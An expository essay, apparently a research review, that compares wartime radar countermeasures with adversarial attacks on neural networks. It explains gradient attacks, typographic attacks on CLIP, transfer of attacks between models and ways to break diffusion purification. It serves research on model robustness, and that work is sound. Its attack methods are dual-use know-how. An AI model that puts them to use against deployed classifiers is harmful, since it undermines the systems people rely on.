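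The repair to the Würzburg was less successful. German forces added Doppler equipment to these radars from the summer of 1943. The best version accepted only echoes shifted in frequency by 200 to 700 hertz, which at the Würzburg's wavelength corresponds to a speed of about 54 to 187 metres per second towards or away from the radar. Foil drifting in a wind of 20 metres per second produces a shift of only 75 hertz, so the filter removes it. A bomber heading straight for the radar at 100 metres per second produces a shift of about 374 hertz and passes the filter. But only motion along the line of sight shifts the frequency. If the same bomber flies at an angle of more than about 58 degrees to that line, its shift drops below 200 hertz and the filter removes it too.

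Production was a bigger limitation than geometry. By January 1945 the Germans had ordered 1,000 sets of this best version but had at most 50 in use, although they built more than 4,000 Würzburgs during the war. O'Dell finds that Window went on degrading the gun and searchlight radars on most nights. In late 1943, night fighters shot down 2.7 bombers for every one shot down by guns, so the guns' share was about 27 per cent. On 24 March 1944 very strong winds scattered the foil, and radar-guided guns accounted for 50 of the 72 bombers lost, or 69 per cent. The comparison isn't clean, because the wind also scattered the bombers, which exposed them individually to the guns. O'Dell is also arguing that electronic warfare decided the night bombing campaign, and loss rates depended on weather and diversions as well. Still, such a large jump is hard to explain if the Würzburgs had already recovered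 from Window.

### Which radars a countermeasure works on

The Würzburg was a ground radar, and the Lichtenstein was carried in the nose of a fighter. Different engineers designed them, and they differed in many ways, but they used similar wavelengths, which was all Window needed to work on both. It would have worked equally well on a British radar in the same band, which is why the British hesitated to use it. When the Luftwaffe used its own foil in October 1943, the strips were 80 centimetres long, which suits a wavelength of about 1.6 metres, closer to the longer wavelengths of older British radars.

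Electronic warfare therefore has something like the transfer of attacks between neural networks. A country can develop a countermeasure against its own radar and expect it to work on a foreign radar it has never examined, provided the wavelength is right. Transfer alone therefore does not distinguish machine learning from electronic warfare. With foil, however, an engineer can predict which radars the attack will work on, because the length of the strip determines the band it affects.

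Countermeasures that exploit a detail of the design carry over much less. Inverse-gain jamming misleads a radar that scans in a cone but does nothing to a monopulse radar on the same frequency. The jamming of Oboe, a British navigation system for bombers, is another example. Stations in England sent radio signals that guided an aircraft along a precise path and told its crew when to release the bombs. The bombing was so accurate that the Germans suspected agents of hiding radio beacons in the factories. For more than a year of bombing, they had little success in jamming the signal. In January 1944 they brought down a Mosquito bomber with Oboe aboard, and what they learned from the wreck let them jam the signal within a week. O'Dell reports that the hit rate fell from 90 per cent to less than 25.

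Secrecy therefore protects a radar well against an attack on a design detail and poorly against one that needs only the wavelength. The boundary between these two kinds of attack is blurred, since even Window required knowing the wavelength. A design choice, conical scanning, also made the Würzburg more vulnerable than it had to be. The scanning slowly rotated the polarisation of the radar's waves, so falling strips returned an echo whatever their orientation. It may be more useful to ask how many facts about a particular radar an attacker needs, and whether its transmissions reveal them.

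### Settings kept for war

The British had expected the Germans to jam Oboe eventually and had new versions ready on much shorter wavelengths. They switched to these immediately and kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy. The deception worked for more than six months.

Armed forces now plan for this routinely with *war-reserve modes*, settings that the owner of a device leaves unused until war. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Warfare (EW) and Command and Control Warfare (C2W) Countermeasures* (1992) defines them as modes that help if opposing commanders do not know about them or misunderstand them beforehand, but that the enemy could exploit or neutralise if it learned of them in advance. The definition covers sensors, navigation aids, weapons and countermeasures. The same directive requires the armed services to give the Defense Intelligence Agency test data on American systems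 sold abroad, presumably because American forces might meet them in enemy hands.

A radar's owner can calculate how a reserve mode will behave under jamming. The enemy lacks the data to do this until the radar transmits in that mode, and the owner's advantage then shrinks with every transmission.

Software has made this kind of surprise much easier. Chain Home, the British radar that entered service in 1938, had circuits wired to send 25 pulses a second, each lasting 20 microseconds. Changing the signal meant changing the hardware. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), another RAND report, explains that a software-defined radar can generate a waveform that nobody has seen before and shift quickly between several. People still wrote the rules that produce these waveforms, so the failure modes are still engineered. But an opponent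 can no longer assume that a signal recorded last month will still be in use tomorrow.

### Why threat libraries take time to reprogram

An aircraft's warning receiver has traditionally identified radars by measuring properties of their signals, such as frequency, pulse length and pulse rate, and comparing them with a stored library of known radars. The US Air Force calls this library a mission data file. If an enemy radar uses a waveform that is missing from the library, the receiver may detect the signal but fail to identify the radar or select a response.

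To update the library, somebody first has to record the new signal. Analysts then work out what kind of radar produced it, programmers write the new entry, testers check it, and ground crews load it onto each aircraft. Vedula and colleagues asked specialists how long the main steps take. Their best-case estimates are for emergency updates that cover a single enemy radar or jammer.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
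|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analysing the signal | Up to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Assembling intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Writing the mission data file | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
| Loading the update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or no update |

These are estimates from interviews, since nobody timed the steps. The specialists said that even an urgent update for one known threat could take weeks or months. Software on the collecting aircraft usually processes a signal in seconds, but people do most of the other steps by hand, and there are too few experts. Updates also queue for a limited number of test computers, which are relatively slow because their hardware is old. The testing is hard to skip, since an error in the file could endanger the aircraft.

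The Air Force has since sped up part of this process. During the Cold War an update could take weeks to months, but Breaking Defense (2025) reports that forces now need one in days or even hours. *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (Losey, 2024) quotes the commander of the wing responsible, who said more than half of its 70 systems could already meet a three-hour target. Older systems with custom-built software are much harder to update this quickly (Breaking Defense, 2025). The three hours probably begin once engineers have usable data, because no organisation can promise to find an unknown signal on schedule. *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, December 2024) reports that the wing's next commander was still looking for a tool to pick out unfamiliar signals automatically.

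Vedula and colleagues conclude that aircraft will need to reprogram themselves in seconds to minutes, and they recommend using machine learning to do it. If the Air Force follows that advice, it will bring learned failure modes into electronic warfare itself.

"Known physics and known design" accurately describes what a radar's owner has, apart from the owner's own miscalculations, such as those over cross-eye jamming. The opponent has the physics and only those parts of the design it has intercepted, captured or inferred. The second step of the objection therefore overstates how quickly engineers could diagnose an enemy device. But the facts they lacked were in somebody's files, and a single defector or crashed Mosquito could supply them. The owner of a neural network already has all its parameters, yet there may be no record anywhere that explains what the network has learned.

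## How an adversarial example works and how much of it can be explained

Anyone who has a network's parameters can calculate a *gradient attack* on it, which uses the arithmetic of training to adjust the picture instead of the parameters. The calculation is easy, but researchers still disagree about why such small adjustments are enough to make the network misclassify the picture.

### A gradient attack step by step

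The attacker starts with a picture that the network classifies correctly and changes it within a *perturbation budget*, the largest change that the experiment allows, often written ε. Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. The usual budget allows each number to change by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range.

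1. Run the picture through the network and compute the *loss*, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability.
2. Work backwards through the network to find how much the loss would change if each input value rose slightly. This list of 3,072 slopes is the *gradient*.
3. Raise every value whose slope is positive and lower every value whose slope is negative, all by the same small step.
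4. If a value has moved further than ε from the original, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat with the new picture until the network misclassifies it or the attacker gives up.

The standard version of this attack is *projected gradient descent*. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write one round of it as

x_new = Π( x + η·sign(∇ₓL) )

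where η is the size of the step, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss and Π stands for step 4. The attack uses only the sign of each slope because the budget limits each value separately, so moving any value by less than the limit would waste some of the budget. Suppose two values have slopes of 3 and −0.2 and the step is 0.01. Raising the first adds about 0.03 to the loss, and lowering the second adds another 0.002. Neither matters much alone, but the picture has thousands of values.

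*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a faster version that takes a single step of the full size ε. With an ε of 0.007, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. That is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. For handwritten digits the paper used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which still leaves the digits easy to read. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in those wrong answers.

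### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with the simplest possible classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The attacker changes each input by ε, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, so every change raises the score. The total increase is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 50. A picture that scored −20 now scores +30, which puts it in the other class.

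If the attacker instead tosses a coin for each input to decide whether to raise or lower it, most of the changes cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.5, each input contributes plus or minus 0.005, and the total is typically about 0.005 × √10,000 = 0.5 from zero. The aligned change is 100 times as effective, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. The chance that a random pattern raises the score by 5 or more is about one in 10²³.

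The main difference from noise jamming is that the adversarial pattern works by alignment rather than power. The aligned and random patterns have the same energy, since each changes 10,000 values by 0.01. If the picture's own values are around 0.5, that is about 1/2,500 of the picture's energy. In the worked radar example, the noise had to be ten times as strong as the echo. To move this classifier's score by 50 with random noise, the attacker would have to change each value by about 1, the full range from black to white.

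Experiments support this arithmetic. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial change. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found the same pattern in a variety of standard models, where random changes caused errors only after many tries and at much larger sizes. Training a network on noise doesn't help much. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with random changes of plus or minus ε still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the attacked digits.

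An attacker doesn't need control of every input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers the cases between a fully aligned and a fully random change. For a linear classifier with *d* inputs, an attacker confined to *m* randomly chosen directions needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest that would work without that limit. With only 1 per cent of the directions available, the change must be about ten times as large, which may still be too small for people to notice.

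Adversarial examples are therefore closer to deception jamming than to noise jamming. A repeater copies its pattern from the radar's pulse, and someone attacking a neural network derives theirs from the weights of the target or of a surrogate model. This makes good performance in noise weak evidence that a classifier will resist attack.

### Early explanations and fragile features

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, so small changes across an input should add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence was the success of a one-step attack. When researchers first described adversarial examples, many suspected that deep networks were too irregular,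 with wild jumps between the examples they had learned.

This explanation is now mostly of historical interest. Salvatore and colleagues point out that repeated attacks work much better than single steps. If a network were linear around a picture, repeating the attack would add nothing, because the slopes would be the same everywhere nearby. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity directly and found that the path from a picture to its attacked version crosses many separate linear regions. The basic arithmetic probably still holds, since small changes can add up if most of them keep pushing in the same direction along that path. But it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

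*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) answered that the patterns are useful. It treats a feature as any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y·f(x)* is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this test is fragile. Suppose a faint texture has an average strength of +0.01 in cat pictures and −0.01 in dog pictures. A network can use the texture to tell cats from dogs. An attacker with a budget of 0.02 can reverse the texture but can't change the shape of an ear.

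To test the idea, the researchers altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then gave it that class's label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained new networks on only these pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

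| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, wrong class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the most convincing result, although its accuracy figures are lower. Under such a rule, every dog might be relabelled "cat", so a network that learned the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and score below the 10 per cent that guessing would get on CIFAR-10. The networks scored above 10 per cent, so they must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds in ordinary pictures.

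This is good evidence for the third step of the objection, that attacks exploit features nobody specified. It also means that part of the weakness lies in the data rather than the network, and a developer who inspects the pictures by eye will miss it. But Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite another researcher who built some that don't. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful at all. The experiment also doesn't list the fragile features, so a developer who accepts the theory still can't say which ones a particular network uses.

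### Superposition

A later explanation is based on how networks store features. A layer of a network holds a list of numbers, and researchers often model each feature as a direction in the space that these numbers define. A layer with twenty numbers has room for only twenty directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more than twenty features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*, and the overlap makes features interfere with one another.

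When the network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. A negative offset, called a bias, removes this interference when the total is small. Suppose one feature overlaps with fifty others by 0.1 each. An ordinary picture might contain two of the fifty at a strength of 0.5 each, which adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, and a bias of −0.15 removes it. An attacker who raises all fifty by 0.05 adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, which is more than the bias can remove. The small changes add up as they do in the linear classifier, but superposition also offers a reason why the network responds to so many irrelevant patterns.

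Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on 30 small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten, because networks pack in more features when each feature is rarer. The attacks were a tenth as large as the average input. When the attacks were constructed from the known features, a network's vulnerability correlated with its number of features per dimension at about 0.99. With ordinary gradient attacks, vulnerability also rose with packing but dipped where features paired up in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

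They also reversed the experiment by giving the small networks adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs. These networks packed in fewer features, and networks without this training had about twice as much interference.

The evidence from ResNet-18, a real image classifier, is less direct, because nobody knows its true features. Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few components in a large learned set. The activity of more attack-resistant versions of ResNet-18 was easier to rebuild, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the standard network, an ordinary picture activated about 126 components, and one altered by a repeated gradient attack activated about 351. A one-step attack raised the number only to 128. One-step attacks often succeed too, so an attack probably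 doesn't need to activate many extra components to work.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with fragile features. The small networks in the study had 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak ones, even at settings where ordinary training kept all 100. This result fits the theory, but the experiment's design made it likely. The published settings imply an attack budget about five to seven times the highest value a weak feature could take, so the attacker could wipe out any of them. Fragile features in real pictures may not separate so cleanly.

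*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) also used sparse autoencoders, but found a more complicated pattern. It estimated the number of features from how evenly activity spreads over the autoencoder's components. Adversarial training doubled this number in some networks trained to separate two classes, and cut it by up to 60 per cent in some trained to separate ten. In ResNet-18, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, more resistant networks should not hold more features in the same space. However, training the autoencoders with different settings can produce different estimates for the same network.

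*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, concludes that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability. Whether the mechanism is necessary or common in deep networks remains unresolved. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) predicts attacks from the geometry of features, but likewise claims only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

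### A geometric explanation from 2026

Salvatore and colleagues describe the problem without referring to features. For each class, they consider every possible picture that a network would confidently assign to it, including pictures that look like nothing to a person. They estimate how many dimensions this set has, which is roughly the number of independent ways its members vary. Real CIFAR-10 pictures of a class vary in about 20 dimensions, but the set for a standard network had about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The set fills nearly all of the space, so every picture lies close to one that the network would confidently assign to a given class, such as cats.

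If this account is right, networks with lower-dimensional classes should resist attack better, and the researchers confirmed this across 18 networks. Even the most resistant network had classes of about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real pictures by the same measure. They got similar results with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to text. The set of pictures that CLIP matched to a string of gibberish was as large as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

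The high dimension is hard to interpret as a cause of the vulnerability because of how the researchers measured it. They found members of each set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence was high, which is itself a gradient attack. If a network is easy to fool, this search ends close to where it began, so the results still look like noise and vary in as many ways as noise does. The high dimension may therefore partly be another measurement of the vulnerability it is supposed to explain. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

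### What an owner can and cannot calculate

The owner of a neural network knows the training procedure and every weight, and can trace any answer through the calculation that produced it. But the owner has no explanation that predicts, before anyone tries them, which inputs will make the network fail. The table shows how far researchers have got toward one.

| Question | Small model with known features | Deployed network |
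|---|---|---|
| Which change harms a given input most? | A formula gives it exactly for a linear model | Gradient steps find a harmful change, which may not be the worst |
| How many inputs can an attacker with a given budget spoil? | For a linear model, compare each score with ε·m·n | Attacks on test inputs give a minimum |
| How many features share the same dimensions? | Researchers chose the features and can count them | Sparse autoencoders give estimates, which can conflict |
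| Which overlaps will an attack exploit? | The angles between feature directions show them | No general method exists |

Even a long series of tests sets only an upper limit on how well the network resists attack. Researchers report *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks available. The true figure may be lower, because someone may invent a stronger attack. The reported figure also applies to only one kind of change and one budget. By contrast, the burn-through formula gave the benefit of frequency agility for any noise jammer that spreads its power evenly, without a separate trial for each one.

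Better tools for finding features would help, but researchers can't easily tell when such tools have worked. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with sparse autoencoders whose component directions barely moved from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

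The objection's premise that nobody can predict a network's failures is already false for small models with known features. It is still true of most deployed networks, with CLIP a partial exception, but further research may change that.

### How developers found typographic attacks on CLIP

CLIP learned from pictures paired with text. According to the list of contributions in Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP was using written words to classify pictures, Radford proposed attacks based on text, and his colleague Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked.

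The team had been examining individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. They generated pictures that activated a neuron strongly and looked for existing pictures that did the same. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one neuron that responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Putting dollar signs on a picture of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. Handwritten notes also worked, so a *typographic attack* like this requires only pen and paper. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP labelled an apple an iPod when it had a note reading "iPod" on it.

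The developers found the weakness by studying the model and published it within about two months of announcing CLIP. This meets the test of anticipation better than Window does, since the Germans understood Window in advance and were still unprepared for it. But the weakness was easier to find than most would be, because a connection between a word and an object makes sense to people, while the patterns in a gradient attack usually mean nothing to them. Someone might have found the weakness just by showing CLIP some labelled objects.

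In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) later traced this failure to particular *attention heads* in CLIP, components that move information from one part of a picture to another. They placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much each head concentrated on that area. A few heads in the second half of the network stood out. To check that these heads caused the errors, the researchers varied how much information the heads passed on from the picture. The attack grew weaker when the heads passed on less and stronger when they passed on more.

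They then switched off the heads responsible, at most about a tenth of the total, without retraining the model. This improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 22 per cent on one standard collection and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 1 per cent. It also made the model worse at reading, so the repair is better suited to a system that identifies skin lesions than to one that has to read road signs. This is the nearest equivalent to radar engineering in this research, because the researchers found a mechanism, tested whether it was the cause and derived a repair from it. The repair came four years after the discovery of the attack.

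Other researchers are working on the same failure. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses typographic attacks as a test case for controlling the model through its features. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) warns that the search through attention heads becomes less reliable as models get deeper, and proposes a method that needs no labelled examples. All of this work began with an attack that was already public, so it shows more progress in diagnosing attacks than in anticipating them.

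Even in CLIP, inspection didn't explain everything the model could do. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but its researchers couldn't find a neuron that represented the city. They suspected that CLIP stored this information across many neurons in some more complicated form. The same search could miss a weakness stored that way, so a developer who inspects a network and finds nothing wrong has learned little about whether it is safe to field.

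## Why an attack built on one model works on another

The odds that an adversarial example transfers depend on what the surrogate and the target have in common. An attacker may know some of this, such as which pictures the target was trained on, without having any of its parameters.

### What an attacker loses by knowing less

For their RAND report, Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the target helps an attacker. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 until it labelled 73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, then attacked it with the one-step gradient attack under five assumptions about the attacker. An attacker without a copy of the classifier had to train a surrogate. An attacker who didn't know the classifier's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers, guessed it wrong.

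| What the attacker knew | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

The attacker who knew neither did about 85 per cent as much damage as the one who knew everything. Blurring the surrogate's training pictures, to imitate an enemy with a different camera, reduced this attacker's damage by only another 2 points.

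A defender who learns that an enemy has stolen a model might replace it with one held in reserve, something like a radar's war-reserve mode. Zhang and colleagues tried this by splitting the training data into three parts and training a separate model on each. Under the black-box attack, these models classified 10 to 12 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 8 per cent for a stolen model trained on all the data, so the reserve models helped very little. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way before classification worked much better against every attacker, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20 per cent.

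The researchers warn against generalising from such a simple model and dataset. CIFAR-10 pictures are very uniform, so even an uninformed attacker's surrogate may closely resemble the target. The attacker could also change every pixel digitally. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Department of Defense run similar tests on the models it actually uses.

### Networks that arrange their features the same way

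RAND's experiment measured transfer but did not explain it. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism based on superposition, in which a network's stored features overlap. The team, at Imperial College London, built networks so narrow that their features had to interfere.

Each input in the main experiment is a list of numbers, and each number is evidence for one class. The right answer is the class with the most total evidence, so the researchers can recompute it after an attack, which is impossible with photographs. The network compresses the list into a few numbers and calculates a score for every class from them. If it has 30 classes but compresses the list into only 10 numbers, evidence for one class also affects the scores of others. The networks still got more than 95 per cent of ordinary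 inputs right.

For a network this simple, the researchers could derive the best attack. Let *w_j* be the direction along which the network reads evidence for the true class, and *w_k* the direction for the wrong class the attacker wants. For a change of fixed overall size, the best attack is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where δ is the list of changes to the input and W is the table of weights that compresses it. In the trained networks, the weights for a class's inputs pointed almost the same way as the direction for that class. The attacker should therefore change the evidence for each class *c* in proportion to *w_c*·(*w_k* − *w_j*), which is how far its direction overlaps with the difference between the other two.

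Suppose a network stores three classes in two numbers, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). An input contains evidence of 0.5 for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and none for class 3. The two stored numbers are then 0.5 and 0.6, which are also the scores for classes 1 and 2, and the network correctly picks class 2. An attacker adds 0.1 of evidence for class 3. The stored numbers become 0.57 and 0.53, and the network picks class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. In another network trained on the same task, the direction for class 3 might be (−0.71, 0.71). The same change would then produce 0.43 and 0.67, widening class 2's lead.

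Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with attacks found by projected gradient descent, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.97 for networks with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes scored 0. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

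The formula depends only on the angles between feature directions, so rotating all of a network's features together leaves the best attack unchanged. Two networks with their features at the same angles should therefore share attacks. The researchers tested this by training networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data.

- When the evidence for each class varied independently, the networks arranged their features almost arbitrarily, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred.
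- When classes tended to appear in pairs, the arrangements were partly alike, and 33 per cent transferred.
- When the classes formed a circle in which neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98 per cent transferred.

Training tends to reduce interference between features that often occur together, so correlations in the data determine much of how the features are arranged. If this also happens in large networks, two developers who share no code could produce models with the same weakness, because their training images show the same kinds of objects together.

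The team looked for the same pattern in vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a set of patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores and used its geometry to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the true one and the attacker's choice. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.89. For example, one attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also pushed the picture towards "ship" and away from "horse". When the layer had ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Networks trained from different random starts again developed similar arrangements.

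Stevinson and colleagues did not measure how often attacks transferred between vision transformers, and some of their other results make the mechanism look less general. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten greatly weakened the interference but hardly protected the network, which classified 11.5 per cent of attacked pictures correctly with the narrow layer and 13.8 per cent with the wide one. They present this as evidence that the narrow layer's reduced capacity is not what makes the network vulnerable. It also suggests that interference in the last layer affects the form an attack takes more than whether an attack is possible.

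The other result concerns *pretraining*, in which developers train a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to their own task. When the researchers started from a transformer pretrained on 14 million pictures, the ten classes ended up in a different order each time. They suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arrange their classes alike because they confuse the same classes, while the pretrained network confused almost none. Developers often start from a pretrained network, so this reason for attacks to transfer may not apply to their models.

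A related proof shows why an attack can work on two networks that are very different inside. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks whose internal numbers are rotated relative to each other but which give the same answer to every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. A change designed for one network's internal numbers usually has little effect when applied to the other's. With 512 internal numbers and a random rotation, only about 3.5 per cent of the effect carries over on average, and half the time it is in the opposite direction.

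Gupta and colleagues then trained ten copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting points. Attacks on the pictures worked nearly as well on new copies as on the originals, while attacks on the internal layers mostly failed. The failure of internal attacks doesn't hinder someone who paints a pattern on a vehicle, because they can only change the input. However, the smallest limit on changes to the picture in the experiment was 0.25, about eight times the usual 8/255 if both use the same scale. Changes that large could draw parts of an object from the wrong class onto the picture.

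### Why large budgets exaggerate transfer

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, note that many experiments on transfer allow a change as large as 16/255 and count any wrong answer as a success. They repeated such tests under stricter conditions, using 500 pictures that every model classified correctly beforehand. The table gives average success against three ordinary classifiers when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50. OPS was the strongest attack they tested among those designed specifically to transfer.

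| Budget and goal | Projected gradient descent | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255, any wrong answer | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| 4/255, any wrong answer | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| 16/255, one chosen wrong answer | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| 4/255, one chosen wrong answer | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A change of 16/255 can carry 16 times as much energy as one of 4/255. An attack allowed the larger change can obscure outlines and textures that any classifier would need. Several models may then fail together even if they share no hidden weakness, for the same reason that several radars fail under heavy noise. Requiring the attack to produce one particular wrong answer is a good check for a shared weakness, because general damage to a picture seldom leads different models to the same mistake.

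Perturbation size alone doesn't explain the high figures, since projected gradient descent had the same budget of 16/255 and rarely succeeded. The surrogate mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on an adversarially trained classifier, the resulting pictures fooled the ordinary classifiers 78.5 per cent of the time. A large budget therefore makes it possible for an attack to work across models, but only some attacks do.

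The objection is about learned features. An attack that transfers is good evidence that different models have learned the same exploitable features only if it works with small changes to the input or produces a wrong answer the attacker chose. By this standard, ordinary classifiers share rather few of these features, though this may not matter to an attacker who only wants the target to fail.

### Defences that fail together

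Wang and colleagues found more shared weaknesses among models that developers had hardened in the same way. They attacked four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures, using images built on the other three each time. At 4/255, projected gradient descent succeeded 5.8 per cent of the time on average, but even white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the target, succeeded only 14 to 42 per cent of the time. Dividing each transfer rate by the target's white-box rate gives an average of about 18 per cent. For ordinary classifiers, the same calculation would give about 3 per cent, assuming that nearly every white-box attack succeeds against them.

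Architecture affected transfer less than training did. The simple attack succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time when built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and used against a hardened one, and 5.6 per cent of the time in the opposite direction.

To look for an explanation, the researchers mapped which pixels each model was sensitive to. The maps for ordinary classifiers looked like noise and overlapped little, while those for hardened classifiers concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture and overlapped more. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features, so an attacker has fewer to exploit, and two hardened networks are probably more likely to depend on the same ones.

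The paper's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, overstates the result for these classifiers. OPS succeeded against the hardened ones only 5.9 per cent of the time, less than half its rate against ordinary ones. The subtitle better fits the results for three hardened image encoders of the same design, which the researchers placed in a system that answers questions about pictures. Pictures designed to attack an encoder called FARE made the system answer wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when it used another encoder, SimCLIP. Attacking SimCLIP directly raised that rate to 12.8 per cent, a difference of only 1.2 percentage points.

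*Purification* is a defence that tries to clean a picture before it reaches the classifier. Simple purifiers blur or compress the picture. Diffusion purifiers add noise and then use an image-generating model to remove it, ideally along with the attack. An ordinary attack designed without accounting for the purifier succeeded only 5 to 6 per cent of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers in the study.

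Wang and colleagues then built attacks through a surrogate, a fast diffusion purifier called DDIM. Because the purifier's noise is random, they ran the picture through it five times at each step and followed the average gradient. At 4/255 the resulting pictures succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average across eight purifiers and one target with no purifier. For the eight purifiers alone, the average was 79.5 per cent, with a range of 58.0 to 96.2. The attack took 2.3 minutes per picture.

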